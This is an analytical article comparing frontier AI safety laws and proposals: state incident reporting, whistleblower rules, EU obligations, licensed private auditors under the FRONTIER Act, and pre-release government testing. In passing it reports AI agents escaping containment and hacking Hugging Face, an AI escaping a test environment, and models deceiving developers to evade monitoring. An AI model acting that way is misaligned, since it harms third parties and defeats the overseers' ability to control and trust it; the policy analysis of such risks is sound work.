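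New York's act leaves more to its regulator than California's does. Large developers must pay the new office's running costs and file a statement, renewed every two years, naming their contacts and, if they are privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the office can also write rules requiring further reports, including after an incident. That power could matter more than the fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that an amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%. A first violation could originally have cost a developer $10 million, and each later one $30 million.

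### Which incidents a developer must report

The short deadlines apply to few events. California and New York define a critical safety incident in four ways:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

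Only deception by a model can trigger a report before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model, these provisions would not require the developer to tell either state until the theft led to injury, death or a catastrophe. By then the report would help investigators more than potential victims. Aviation authorities collect accounts of near misses to help prevent accidents, and a frontier developer's near misses are probably more informative than its disasters, which will hopefully be rare.

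The narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable. Developers' security teams deal with attempted intrusions constantly, and a small state office could not use a report on every one. But a definition could cover more than deaths without covering every failed intrusion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), for example, the definition in the federal discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act did not require actual harm, although it omitted deceptive models.

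### Whistleblowers and outside audits

California gives detailed protection to a narrow group of employees. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly reports to officers and directors. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

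A covered employee, however, is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds models and notices a danger may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53. It gives them less help when the danger is serious but the company has broken no law, as is likely when a company faithfully follows a poor safety plan.

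New York's act offers no such protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* lists whistleblower rules and outside audits among the provisions removed before the final version. CSIS considers dropping the whistleblower rules a missed opportunity because they cost little and researchers commonly regard them as highly effective.

Illinois kept both. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party to examine whether it is complying with the law. An auditor with proper access could discover that a company had skipped tests it promised to run, which would be hard to learn from the published framework. The audit is less useful if the company promised too few tests. Illinois also has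 no system for licensing the auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. The federal draft would have created one.

### Massachusetts, Michigan and an emerging consensus

Two more states were considering similar laws when CSIS surveyed the field in June 2026, and both bills were at an earlier stage than Illinois's. Massachusetts S. 2630 closely follows California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines, and optional outside evaluation.

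Michigan H.B. 4668 is the more unusual bill. It would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It also sets its threshold by spending instead of computing operations. It covers a model if the developer spent more than $5 million on computing for that model and more than $100 million on models over the previous 12 months. CSIS suspects that the sponsors had DeepSeek's cheap R1 model in mind. The bill was not close to final approval in June, and CSIS thought the audit requirement might well disappear, as it had in California. Both legislatures finish their two-year sessions around the turn of the year, when unpassed bills will lapse.

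CSIS sees the state laws as part of a wider consensus. All nine frameworks in its comparison, which included European rules, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, called for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. Nearly all also included security measures. The frameworks differed much more in which models and harms they covered.

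Some of the same people helped write many of these texts. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani helped write both the California report and a different part of the Code. The same few companies also advised legislators across these jurisdictions. CSIS concludes that the rules evolved together and that the EU did not simply export its own.

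Because the nine groups overlapped and consulted the same companies, their agreement on the same four measures is weaker evidence that the measures work than it would be if they had reached it independently. It mainly shows what those companies will accept. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as a minimum common denominator. Legislators also repeatedly left out stronger provisions. California's senators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and none of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

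### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All providers must prepare technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A provider whose model reaches this threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, although it may argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

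These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act gives few details, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice with help from industry and civil society. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Commission published the final Code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but the Commission has no agreed list of measures to check the company's conduct against.

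The Code is stricter than the American state laws in several respects. It requires outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators. Industry representatives complained that this exceeded the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Code gives providers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for lesser harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Providers must therefore report a serious breach to the regulator even if nobody is hurt, whereas California and New York would require a report only if the incident met another part of their definition.

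European rules, however, give the public less to read. Under the Code, a company sends its full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, and publishes summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. California relies far more on outside readers. The European approach lets officials see material that a company would never publish, but journalists and rival researchers are less likely to notice what the officials have missed.

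The Commission could not enforce these duties with fines until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Article 101 of the AI Act caps a provider's fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap would be €600 million. California's $1 million limit is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company it applies to, although the state can fine several violations separately.

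Four months is too short to judge the Commission's enforcement. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025. An AI Act case that began in August 2026 and moved at the same speed would end in late summer 2028. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The threat of a fine may influence companies in the meantime, but the Commission has not yet shown how strict it will be.

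### The first year of SB 53

California has the longest American record with these duties, though it is still short. Developers responded to its law, SB 53, partly by publishing new documents. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This was a reasonable way to distinguish legal duties from wider ambitions. It also means that the state can hold Anthropic only to the framework, and the company remains free to depart from the policy.

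In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this. *Fortune* reported the company's explanation that the framework was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards for models that could also operate autonomously for long periods. Without a law, the dispute would have been only about whether OpenAI had kept its word. SB 53 made it a question of legal compliance, but the answer depended on what OpenAI had meant by its own wording.

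The law performed worse when OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blamed the law's compute threshold, but lowering it might not have made the incident reportable. Even if the model had been covered, its developer would have had to report the hack only if it led to death, injury or a catastrophe, or if the agents had deceived the company in the way the statute describes.

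Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to choose the narrower one. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have imposed stronger duties, including incident reports within 72 hours. But it used the same compute threshold, so if McCandlish is right about the cause, it might not have covered the incident either.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute's text largely supports this objection. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries of internal risk assessments, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or inspect a laboratory. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade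 secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, but the act sets out no routine procedure for officials to read it.

The Carnegie report is more optimistic about verification and describes the approach as empowering public bodies to check industry's claims. But it wants California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. It also treats how detailed a framework should be as something the state has yet to decide. These are large gaps in a policy whose name refers to verification.

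Several contributors to the report know the law firsthand, and some have since moved to organisations with a stake in it. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised the project, has joined OpenAI. Their experience makes the report useful on implementation, but its support for the general approach does not come from disinterested outsiders.

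The public will have a little more information from 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start reporting each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General on the disclosures that covered employees have made. Both reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may show how often something went wrong but not where. By the same date the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and McCandlish's figures are an obvious reason to recommend a change.

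### Whether a company can comply with a weak plan

The main objection to this kind of law is that a company can comply by writing itself an undemanding plan and following it. SB 53 requires a framework to address ten subjects, but it sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. The company decides when a model counts as dangerous and what to do then. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

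The penalty clause also gives developers a perverse incentive to make vague promises. The Attorney General can prove that a company broke a promise to delay release until an outside laboratory had completed a named test, but would have almost nothing to prove against a company that promised only to consider outside testing where appropriate. Before the law, developers could publish ambitious plans at little legal risk, so making promises enforceable may lead them to make more cautious ones.

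Defenders reply that publication exposes such plans. Researchers can compare them, journalists can ask why one company tests for a danger that another ignores, and employees can see when practice falls short of the plan. There is evidence that researchers can make such comparisons. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Outsiders could not make that comparison if the companies published nothing.

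Exposing a weakness changes a company's conduct only if the company then faces consequences for it. A large customer might insist on better safeguards, or an insurer might charge more. Neither is sure to protect people outside the contract, who would bear much of the harm from an engineered disease or a large cyberattack. The company also weighs a low grade from a research group against the commercial rewards of releasing a better model. Publication therefore helps outsiders see when a plan is missing or plainly thin, but does little to improve one that sounds respectable.

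Stricter drafting would help in places. New York's demand for detail makes an empty description harder to defend, and its regulator can ask for more. Illinois's auditors may find that a developer has no reliable procedure for keeping an apparently precise commitment. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers to mitigate systemic risks whether or not they have promised to. A provider that writes a poor plan and follows it may still breach the Act. Under SB 53, the same provider would generally avoid a fine if its documents covered the required subjects and were not materially misleading.

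Newsom now accepts much of the objection. Americans for Responsible Innovation quote him as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after the hacking incidents, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations that followed in November would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and have independent bodies test and verify their models throughout training, development and deployment.

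The proposals would also widen incident reporting, require companies to have verified ways to shut down a model, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency. Another proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political philosopher Rob Reich, advised on the report.

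A state baseline would directly address weak safety plans, since no company could promise less than the minimum. But officials would have to decide what counts as adequate while researchers still disagree, which is the difficulty that disclosure was supposed to avoid. Officials could begin with requirements that depend less on unsettled science, such as protecting model weights, reporting escapes and letting an outsider see the test results. Newsom cannot run for a third term and leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt any of these requirements.

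## Private auditors licensed by the government

A government that sets a minimum standard for safety plans needs people who can tell a good plan from a poor one, and many of those people work for AI companies. One proposal would have government-licensed private auditors judge the plans instead. The government would decide how safe it wants developers to be, license auditors who can measure this, and require each developer to hire one. The term for these auditors in American bills is "independent verification organizations", or IVOs.

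### Regulatory markets

The idea owes most to Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who later advised Newsom, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that government lacks the knowledge to regulate AI well (a technical deficit), while companies that regulate themselves have the knowledge but do not answer to voters (a democratic deficit). They propose that an elected government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to pay a licensed regulator, but the regulators would devise their own methods and compete for clients. The government could revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients failed to meet the required outcomes.

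For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum number of deaths per million miles. One private regulator might rely on simulated crashes and another on sensors in every car. The government would not need to know in advance which method was better, because it could tell from the death rate.

The best argument for using private auditors is that the government could draw on expertise it would struggle to employ. A public agency has to recruit AI researchers against companies that pay far more, and a model can be out of date before a formal rule is written. A private auditor could replace a test as soon as it no longer suited newer models. Lori Trahan's office (2026) calls IVOs "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" for this reason. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, also prefers competing verifiers to technical rules fixed in law,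 as does Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the nonprofit that has campaigned hardest for IVOs.

Catastrophic risk fits the theory less well than road deaths do, because catastrophes are too rare to provide a useful count. If a developer's models had a 10% chance each year of causing a disaster, its auditor would still have about a 59% chance of a clean record after five years. A very good auditor, whose client ran a risk of 1% a year, would have a 95% chance. Officials could not tell the two auditors apart by their results. They would have to judge the auditors' methods instead, which would require some of the technical knowledge they had hoped to get from the auditors.

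Supporters also disagree about whether to make the scheme compulsory. Dean Ball's version, which he calls private governance, is voluntary. Developers that submit to a private body get protection from some lawsuits in return. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, offered a similar bargain and failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut has enacted a weaker version, a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates help a company in court but don't fully shield it. The leading federal bill would make auditing compulsory for the largest developers and give the legal protection to the auditors.

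### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. An AI system had escaped from its developer's test environment that week. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

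The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier have all the duties of the tier below. The financial thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
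| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does; register with the government; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

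Three hypothetical companies illustrate the tiers. Alder has trained a model with 2×10^26 operations and has spent $300 million on AI. It is a frontier developer, but it spends too little to reach the next tier, regardless of its revenue. Birch has also passed the compute threshold and has $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending, so it is a large developer. California would not count Birch as large, because its law requires annual revenue above $500 million. Cedar, with $8 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending, is a very large developer and must retain an IVO. With only $4 billion in revenue, Cedar would not need one even if it had spent $50 billion.

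Unlike California's law, the bill would make a developer report stolen weights or a loss of control even if no one had been hurt. A case like the Hugging Face hack would probably have to be reported if the model had passed the compute threshold. The bill also drops useful whistleblower provisions, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes it for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Members of the public can report a safety incident in confidence, and an employee could presumably do the same, but the July text does not protect employees from being fired for it.

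*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later. The July terms are therefore not final.

### What an IVO would do

The bill makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing IVOs. This official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules: the minimum content of a safety framework, the terms for licensing IVOs, and the tests for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger further duties. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the only basis for the office is a single line in the bill's definitions, which says that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the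 Under Secretary. No section of the bill funds the office, and the fees it charges developers cover only the cost of registration.

To get a licence, an applicant must submit a plan that sets out its tests and measurements, how it will keep them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

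Large developers such as Birch need only a compliance auditor, who requires no licence and checks whether the company follows its own framework. An IVO assesses whether the framework itself is good enough, and how the company governs itself, watches for new risks and deals with those it finds. The bill uses this review to address companies that write undemanding frameworks and follow them, but the review applies only to the top tier. Birch could still choose a weak framework if it met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements.

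An IVO can see unredacted documents, question staff, and examine systems, including models that the developer uses only internally. It must report at least every six months. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so in principle the developer can't negotiate over a private draft. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any faults, and the IVO has seven more days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

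If the IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order, but the IVO has no power to stop the model. Compliance auditors don't have to make such referrals, so the government has no equivalent early warning about a company like Birch.

Under the standard that IVOs apply, a developer passes if its precautions ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This is looser than it sounds. Read as a simple sum, it would allow a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits to carry a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only $50 billion. Few people would call such a model safe, and the harm could fall on anyone, even though the benefits would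 go largely to the company and its customers. An auditor would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and the developer would supply much of the evidence about the benefits. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could rule out the worst results, but the bill does not require them to.

### What a breach would cost

A developer that breaks the rules on reporting or verification faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If Cedar refused its IVO access to a system for 30 days, it could owe up to $30 million, about 1% of its average annual revenue. That fine would hurt Cedar without threatening its business. Two separate breaches over the same 30 days could cost it $60 million.

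The reporting penalties apply to the lowest tier too, unlike the main penalty clauses in California and New York. Alder could therefore owe $30 million, a tenth of what it had spent on AI in three years, for concealing an incident for 30 days. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports can sue for the penalties.

Cedar would face a fine for denying its IVO access, failing to answer a report or misleading the government, but the bill lists no fine for an answer that the IVO considers inadequate. Under the July text, a developer could apparently publish an unfavorable report, explain why it disagreed and carry on, unless the danger was imminent or the new rules required it to act. Publicity would put some pressure on the company, as it does in California, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment.

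### Who chooses the auditor

The developer would choose and pay its IVO. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, considers this the main flaw in the design. He argues that it gives auditors a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards, because a strict auditor risks losing its client to a lenient one. Once developers learn which auditors are lenient, the others have to relax their standards or go without work. The interviewer in The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance* also asked Hadfield and Freedman what would stop companies from choosing the most permissive certifier.

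The small number of potential clients makes this worse. The country has about five to ten frontier companies, and not all of them would reach the top tier. An IVO with three clients of equal size would lose a third of its income if one left. An accounting firm with thousands of clients would usually lose far less, yet accountants have not always been honest.

Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, is the standard example of a failed private auditor. Enron manipulated its accounts and Andersen allowed it to, according to a letter from former members of the US audit regulator quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Former Board Members Speak Out Against Legislative Effort to Eliminate PCAOB*. Enron had been the fifth-largest company in the country, and thousands of its employees lost their jobs and retirement savings. Consumer Federation of America's *PCAOB Fact Sheet* (2025) puts investors'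 losses from Andersen's failures, including those at Sunbeam and Waste Management, at more than $300 billion. Market discipline did put Andersen out of business, but only after investors had lost their money. American accountants already needed state licences, so a licence alone does not guarantee independence.

Credit-rating agencies failed in a similar way before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of this, but a bank could also take its business to another agency if it disliked a rating. *The Inspector*, an anonymous blog post on thesythesis.ai, says the federal proposal copies the model that failed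 in 2008. That overstates the likeness, since a rating agency did not have to send its doubts to a regulator, but AI developers would pay their auditors just as banks paid the agencies.

Supporters of IVOs expect competition to raise standards, because a respected certificate would help a developer win customers. But customers have little reason to pay for protection against harm that falls mostly on other people, so the market is least likely to reward strict auditing of the risks that the bill addresses.

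### Ways to keep auditors independent

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the licence. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their funding sources. An IVO loses its licence if the models it has verified prove inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. The Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, must report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence. This report would be a good way to notice if developers were starting to favour the most lenient auditors, but Congress would still have to act on it.

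The July text has some odd gaps. It bars large developers from tying their compliance auditors' pay to the result, but leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. It also does not specify when a developer may dismiss an IVO. A company could follow every payment rule and still replace a strict auditor at the end of its contract. Longer fixed terms would help, as would requiring the Under Secretary to approve any change of auditor.

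The bill also makes IVOs largely immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The bill grants this immunity because a single disaster could bankrupt any auditing firm, and few firms would take the work without protection. But it also removes one reason for auditors to be careful, and leaves the loss of a licence as the main deterrent. Weil would replace the arrangement with compulsory liability insurance, so that the people assessing the risk would lose their own capital if they misjudged it.

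A simpler change would be for the government to assign the auditors. Each developer would pay into a common fund, and officials would choose which licensed IVO examined it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) provides unusually direct evidence that this can work. It describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally hired their own environmental auditors, who regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

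The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assignment alone would achieve. Its audits were also easier to recheck, because a second inspector could measure the same chimney, whereas two honest IVOs might disagree about how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon. Still, the FRONTIER Act already includes a version of the recheck, since the Under Secretary can order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. Adding assignment would have few drawbacks and would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. It would reduce the competition that attracts people to regulatory markets, but IVOs could still compete on methods to win and keep their licences. It would also give officials more influence, and a developer might reasonably fear that a hostile administration would pick its auditor for political reasons. Random assignment among licensed IVOs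 would largely address that fear.

After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let companies keep paying their financial auditors but created a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect those auditors. The arrangement has lasted more than twenty years, but safeguards of this kind depend on political support. In April 2025 a House committee approved a proposal to abolish the board, which prompted the former members' letter.

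### Trade secrets and cost

Industry's complaint about trade secrets, which Patrick Hedger of NetChoice made to the Washington Examiner about the June draft, also applies to the July bill. An IVO sees everything it reasonably needs, and a developer may impose only "narrowly tailored" security rules on it. The public version of the report can leave out trade secrets, and the papers that officials hold are exempt from freedom of information requests. Even with these redactions, if there are only two or three IVOs, each will probably know the secrets of several rival laboratories, and its staff may later want to work for one of them. The Under Secretary would need strict rules on changing jobs, which would make auditing a less attractive career.

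Nobody yet knows what an IVO would charge, but cost is a weak objection for the top tier. Even if Cedar paid $50 million a year, the total over three years would be 1% of its AI spending. The annual compliance audit could be a bigger burden for Birch. At $5 million a year, it would equal 7.5% of the company's revenue over the same period, though less than 1% of its AI spending. The Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin defended the tiers by saying they spare smaller firms "unnecessary federal red tape", and Alder would not need an auditor.

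### Whether enough auditors exist

The shortage of audit methods may be a bigger problem than the shortage of auditing firms. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework in June and found that the blueprint's third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem. Under the Act, each IVO proposes its own measurements and a new office decides whether they are adequate. If no good measurements are available, the office must either refuse licences or approve weak plans, and it will be under pressure to get the scheme running.

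*The Inspector* overstates its case in arguing that independent oversight is impossible because auditing a frontier model takes the same skill as building one. An auditor who couldn't train a rival model could still check whether a company ran the tests it promised, fixed the problems those tests found and kept its model weights secure. Judging whether the tests would catch a deceptive model is much harder, and an IVO would want people with recent experience inside a frontier laboratory to do it. Many of them own shares in their former employers. A strict independence rule would exclude them, but loosening it would weaken the bill's main safeguard.

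Subcontracting would ease the shortage a little. An IVO could hire a specialist laboratory to assess biological risks while remaining responsible for the whole report. Nat Purser, director of US policy at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Demand for auditors is already growing without a licensing system. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If those auditors come mostly from the same small pool, some future IVOs will already have the largest developers as clients when they apply for a licence.

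The bill allows for a slow start. A very large developer must retain an IVO within a year of the government licensing the first one with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the first IVO got its licence at the end of 2027, Cedar could wait until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. The delay would be longer if no suitable applicant came forward. In the meantime, Cedar would have only a compliance auditor, who would check whether Cedar was following its own plan.

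## Government testing and approval before release

The FRONTIER Act's private auditors could report a dangerous model to the government but could not block its release. Some legislators want government officials to examine the most capable models before release, to decide whether developers may release them, or both.

### Why the state might test models itself

A carmaker can recall a faulty car, so regulators can deal with many faults after the cars go on sale. Withdrawing an AI model would not undo some of the harms it could cause. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but that would not contain a disease that someone had already engineered with the model's help. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model either, because anyone may have kept a copy. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails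 for growth* (2026) lists the lack of stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI.

In 1960 an American company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, refused to approve it and kept asking for better evidence of safety. Before she got it, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The United States avoided most of the harm because the company needed clearance before it could sell the drug.

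The government also has knowledge that companies lack. To judge whether a model's instructions for building a nuclear weapon would work, a tester has to know how such weapons work, and much of that is secret. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, partly because it considers "government expertise and sensitive data especially valuable" when a model's abilities are new. This argument is strongest for nuclear weapons and weaker for hacking, where companies employ many of the best specialists. Drawing on the government's knowledge also doesn't always require a mandate. In 2025, Anthropic and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, though no law required them to.

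Americans already expect a company to satisfy regulators with evidence of safety before it sells a new medicine, puts a new type of airliner into service or starts a reactor. Without such a rule, the government has to prove that a product is dangerous, often with evidence that only the company holds. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of one of the new bills, wants to shift that burden to AI developers. She said they should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

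Aviation also shows how official approval can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration had the power to refuse certification to the Boeing 737 MAX, but it left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees and certified the aircraft in 2017. Two crashes killed 346 people before authorities around the world grounded it. An AI regulator would probably start out just as dependent on developers for information, so a power of refusal is worth little unless the government also has examiners who can reach their own conclusions.

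### Five proposals

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models. A year later, Senate Democrats proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models. Republican Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord.

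Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Maloy released a draft of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), the fifth proposal and a November policy paper carried by The Washington Sun, would grade models by how dangerous they are. The table compares the four proposals other than the blocked bill.

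| Proposal | Who examines the model | When | Against what standard | With what result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Before it reaches the market | No pass mark at first; the tests inform later rules | The developer cannot deploy it without taking part |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release | Conditions for a licence | The developer cannot release it without approval |
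| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal or external deployment | Safety standards set by the government | The Commerce Secretary can block it |
| November framework | Independent examiners inside the company | While the company makes its decisions | Published hazard levels | Greater danger requires stronger safeguards |

### Testing without a pass mark

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, developers would have to submit any system above a set compute threshold for testing before putting it on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. ObjectSecurity, a cybersecurity company, explains that the bill bars deployment unless the developer meets its obligations to the programme. Unlike a licensing law, the bill would therefore apparently let a developer that cooperated fully release a model that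 had done badly in the tests.

LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the penalty for refusing at no less than $1 million a day, whereas the FRONTIER Act's daily fines for a violation are at most $1 million. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme, which could include classified tests and attempts by experts to make a model misbehave.

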